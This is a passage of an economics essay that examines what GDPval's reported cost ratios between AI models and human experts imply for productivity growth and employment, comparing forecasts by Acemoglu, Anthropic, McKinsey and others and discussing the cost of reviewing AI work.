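Still, they show how much the time saved depends on what happens to a failed draft. No submission was good enough, so w is zero, and under the try-once formula all the time spent on the agent would be wasted. But if repairing the draft takes 42 minutes and starting fresh takes 78, the agent would save time as long as running it and reviewing its code took less than 36 minutes.

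## What the ratio can show about jobs and growth

One can argue from the cost of one task that many jobs will disappear, output will grow very fast, or both. The argument is that models do expert tasks for 1% of what experts cost, so firms will use models instead of experts, and that tasks like these make up much of paid work.

Marketing AI Institute comes close to making this argument. It combines GDPval with a forecast that models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027, and concludes that "no one can afford to remain skeptical." The two growth estimates examined below don't rely on the hundredfold figure. One is older than GDPval, and the other uses its own measure of time saved. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how to measure the time AI saves, quotes the figure mainly to point out that it is "model time."

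Steve Hanke, an economist at Johns Hopkins, says AI costs more than hiring people, according to TechSpot's *Economist Steve Hanke says AI won't destroy most jobs* (2026). On GDPval's figures, this is true of GPT-4o, which made tasks about 11% more expensive once a person had reviewed its work and redone the failures, but not of GPT-5.

### From cost savings to growth

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result, to estimate the economy-wide productivity gain from savings on particular tasks. The gain is roughly the affected tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average proportional cost saving on them.

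A hundredfold cost ratio means a saving of 99%. After review and rework, GPT-5's cost ratios are 1.18 for one try and 1.63 for unlimited tries, which mean savings of 15% and 39%. If the affected tasks made up 5% of the economy, a number chosen only for illustration, the gain would be about 5% with the hundredfold ratio, 0.8% with one try and 1.9% with unlimited tries. Using 100 instead of the other ratios multiplies the gain by between 2.5 and 6.5. Because no saving can exceed 100%, the multiple can't be much larger, and it hardly matters here whether the naive ratio is 100 or GPT-5's actual 474.

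Acemoglu uses a 4.6% share of the economy and a 27% saving in labor costs, which comes from early experiments with AI assistants. Labor is only part of a task's cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%, and the productivity gain is 0.66% over ten years. The 27% saving lies between the 15% and 39% figures for GPT-5. Replacing the 27% with 99% would raise the ten-year gain to about 2.4%, still only about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

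But the formula is an approximation for small changes, and a 99% fall in price is large. The calculation also assumes that the amount of work stays fixed, but people may order many more legal memos if each costs a hundredth as much. Economists often assume instead that people keep spending the same share of their income on something when it gets cheaper. They would then buy a hundred times as many memos, and the choice of ratio would matter much more. The table shows both cases, again with a 5% share.

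| Cost ratio | Source of the ratio | Saving | Gain, same amount of work | Gain, same share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | GPT-5, one try | 15% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1.63 | GPT-5, unlimited tries | 39% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 2.50 | GPT-5.5, one try (estimate) | 60% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 100 | OpenAI's announcement | 99% | 5.0% | 26% |
| 474 | GPT-5, fees only | 99.8% | 5.0% | 36% |

The gains of 26% and 36% require people to find uses for at least 100 times as many deliverables without paying anyone to review them. If an expert has to review each one, the cost ratio is far below 100.

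A forecast depends at least as much on its inputs as on its formula. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's forecast with one by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula with different assumptions and got a very different result.

People who are optimistic about AI still disagree about how fast the economy will grow. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has talked of 10–15%.

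A calculation like Acemoglu's gives a rough idea of what double-digit growth would require. After ten years of 10% growth, output would be 2.1 times as high as after ten years of 2% growth. If AI saved 99% on each task it took over, and the mix of work stayed the same with no extra investment, it would have to take over tasks that make up more than half the economy to produce that difference.

### How much of the work the tasks fill

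GDPval doesn't provide the share of GDP affected. Workers in its 44 occupations earn $3 trillion a year, about a tenth of US GDP, so a 5% share would mean that tasks like GDPval's fill about half of their working time. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't measure that fraction of working time. Experts gave the public tasks an average rating of 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness, but a task can be typical of a job and still take up little of the week. Multiplying $3 trillion by 99% therefore doesn't give a valid estimate of the savings.

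Suppose such tasks fill half of someone's 40-hour week and a model does them 100 times faster. The week's work would then take 20 hours and 12 minutes, making the whole job 1.98 times as fast. A model that did the tasks instantly would only make the job twice as fast. GPT-5's speed ratio for unlimited tries with review is 1.39, which would make the job 1.16 times as fast.

In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic used its model Claude to make rough estimates of how workers divide their time. Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analyzing and rewriting programs. If both tasks went 100 times faster, the whole job would go about 1.6 times as fast.

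OpenAI wrote in the announcement that most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks." Brand and Burnham reached a similar conclusion in February 2026, after comparing GDPval with two other tests of economically valuable work. They expect models with high scores to be really useful, but not to bring "end-to-end automation of digital professions," because the tested tasks are too self-contained. They think people would do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

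Scores at that time also varied widely between tests. The best model won or tied 74% of comparisons on GDPval. The top score was 30% on APEX-Agents, where models must find what they need among irrelevant files, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, whose freelance projects took people 29 hours on average. Brand and Burnham suspect that the software used to run the models lowered their scores on the two harder tests, so the gap may overstate the difference in ability. Still, a cost ratio from GDPval can't be applied to all digital work.

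*Remote Labor Index* (2025) includes a measure better suited to economic arguments, called "autoflation." It tracks how far AI lowers the total cost of a fixed set of projects, counting a saving only when AI can deliver acceptable work for less than the freelancer charged. Suppose 100 projects cost $600 each, and AI can do four of them for $6 each. The cost ratio on those four is 100, but the total cost falls by only about 4%.

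### From cheaper tasks to fewer jobs

Whether a firm replaces an expert depends on the full cost of using the model. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the model must produce the work cheaply, and a person must be able to verify it affordably. More computing power helps with production, but verification depends on scarce human time and experience. Verification could get faster and still become more expensive if experts' wages rise by a larger percentage than their checking speed.

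An estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey suggests that AI is only marginally worthwhile for many tasks. EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026) reports that McKinsey put the value of cost-effective AI use on selected workplace tasks at $2.52 trillion a year worldwide. A 30% increase in AI costs would cut that by 34%, to $1.67 trillion. If AI cost 1% as much as people, the same increase would only raise its cost to 1.3% and barely change the saving, so AI must have a much smaller cost advantage on many of McKinsey's tasks.

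Cheaper computing won't necessarily widen that advantage. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that the price of AI of a given quality fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more and more tokens.

Even a large saving doesn't necessarily reduce employment. If lawyers can write briefs in half the time, a firm can employ half as many lawyers or sell twice as many briefs, and the ratio is the same in both cases. The outcome depends on how much more clients buy when the price falls, which GDPval doesn't measure.

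AI's overall effect on jobs was still hard to see in mid-2026. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes that economist, Peter McCrory, as saying he doesn't "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market." National figures can hide losses in particular occupations, and they are weak evidence about the effects of later models.

### If people check less

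GPT-5's ratios of 1.1 to 1.6 probably understate what cheap AI work could do, partly because it makes some work worthwhile that nobody would have paid an expert to do. A shopkeeper who would never spend $361 on a market analysis may spend 76 cents on one, and will probably just read the result without a formal review. The shopkeeper gains, and no expert loses a job. But the analysis must be worth less than $361 to the shopkeeper, or they would have hired an expert, so valuing all such work at expert rates would exaggerate growth.

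Review could also become rarer as models improve, which could restore a good part of the hundredfold cost advantage. For a model that never fails and costs $3.61 per run (the most that GPT-5.2 could have cost on OpenAI's figures), the work is 4 times cheaper than an expert's if a professional reviews every deliverable and 30 times cheaper if the professional reviews one in ten.

It is hard to know when a model is reliable enough to use without checking. In Lijo's example, an error takes ten hours to undo, and checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain one. To establish that with 95% confidence, a firm would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. At GDPval's 109 minutes each, this would take about 640 hours. A firm that already reviews every draft will eventually check that many, but a single error would mean 352 drafts were no longer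 enough, and the firm would presumably have to start again with a new model.

Another model could do the checking instead. Lijo tested this on short briefs of figures from company filings, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewing drafts that sometimes contained a planted error. When it looked up all nine lines of a brief, it caught every error. But when Lijo told it that 3% of drafts were wrong, when in fact 30% were, it usually looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The main run of 540 sessions cost $9.27 at list prices, so AI review could be very cheap where a reviewer can look up the right answer. It is harder to see how this would work for a brochure or a legal strategy, which take judgment to review.

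Firms may also accept more errors. Lijo reanalyzes an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants who also received an overview of prompting took 26 minutes instead of 38, but gave the right answer 60% of the time instead of 84.5%. Lijo calculates that the time saved was worth the extra errors only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. A firm that recorded only the consultants' hours would have seen a 30% time saving and missed the extra errors.

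### Evidence from use

In trials that compare people working with and without AI, the measured time includes at least the checking they do before handing over the work. The results Lijo collects vary a lot. Programmers using the coding assistant Copilot finished a self-contained task in 56% less time, or 2.3 times as fast. In METR's trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used early-2025 AI tools. In a follow-up later that year, returning developers took 18% less time with AI, but there were only nine of them.

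*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the value AI produces per unit of energy, compares experts using AI with AI working alone. Experts with AI took 23% less time than experts without it, a 1.3-fold speedup, although the margin of error includes no saving. AI alone took 87% less time, a speedup of about 8-fold. Most of the measured saving therefore appeared only when AI did the work without the expert.

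Anthropic estimates a larger time saving than most trials have found. Claude read 100,000 conversations with its users and estimated how long each task had taken with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and AI cut that time by about 80%, a fivefold speedup. The estimates are rough, but on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, they ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' own estimates did (a rank correlation with the true times of 0.44, against 0.50 for the developers).

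Anthropic weighted these savings by time and wages, and counted no gain for tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. If the whole US economy adopted current models over ten years, labor productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points a year, roughly doubling its recent rate. A hundredfold speedup on the same tasks would have raised it by about 5 points.

However, Anthropic acknowledges that its figures may be too high because it couldn't see what people did after the conversation, including any checking. GDPval's graders spent 27% as long on a review as an expert needed for the task. If Claude's users spent the same share of the original time on checking, the 80% time saving would fall to 53%, and the growth estimate to about 0.8 points. That is probably too pessimistic, since people do some of their checking during the conversation. According to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and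 Productivity*, a vendor's blog post, Anthropic later reduced its growth estimate to about 1.0 point to allow for unreliable results.

OpenAI has tested whether higher GDPval scores go with greater use. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that weekly requests to frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November. Departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to shift faster toward frontier models, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments. That would explain only about 12% of the variation, and with so few departments it could easily be chance. The correlation also concerns the quality of the models' work, not their speed or cost. Request counts can overstate the number of tasks completed, since someone who has to ask four times to get a usable answer adds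 four to the total.
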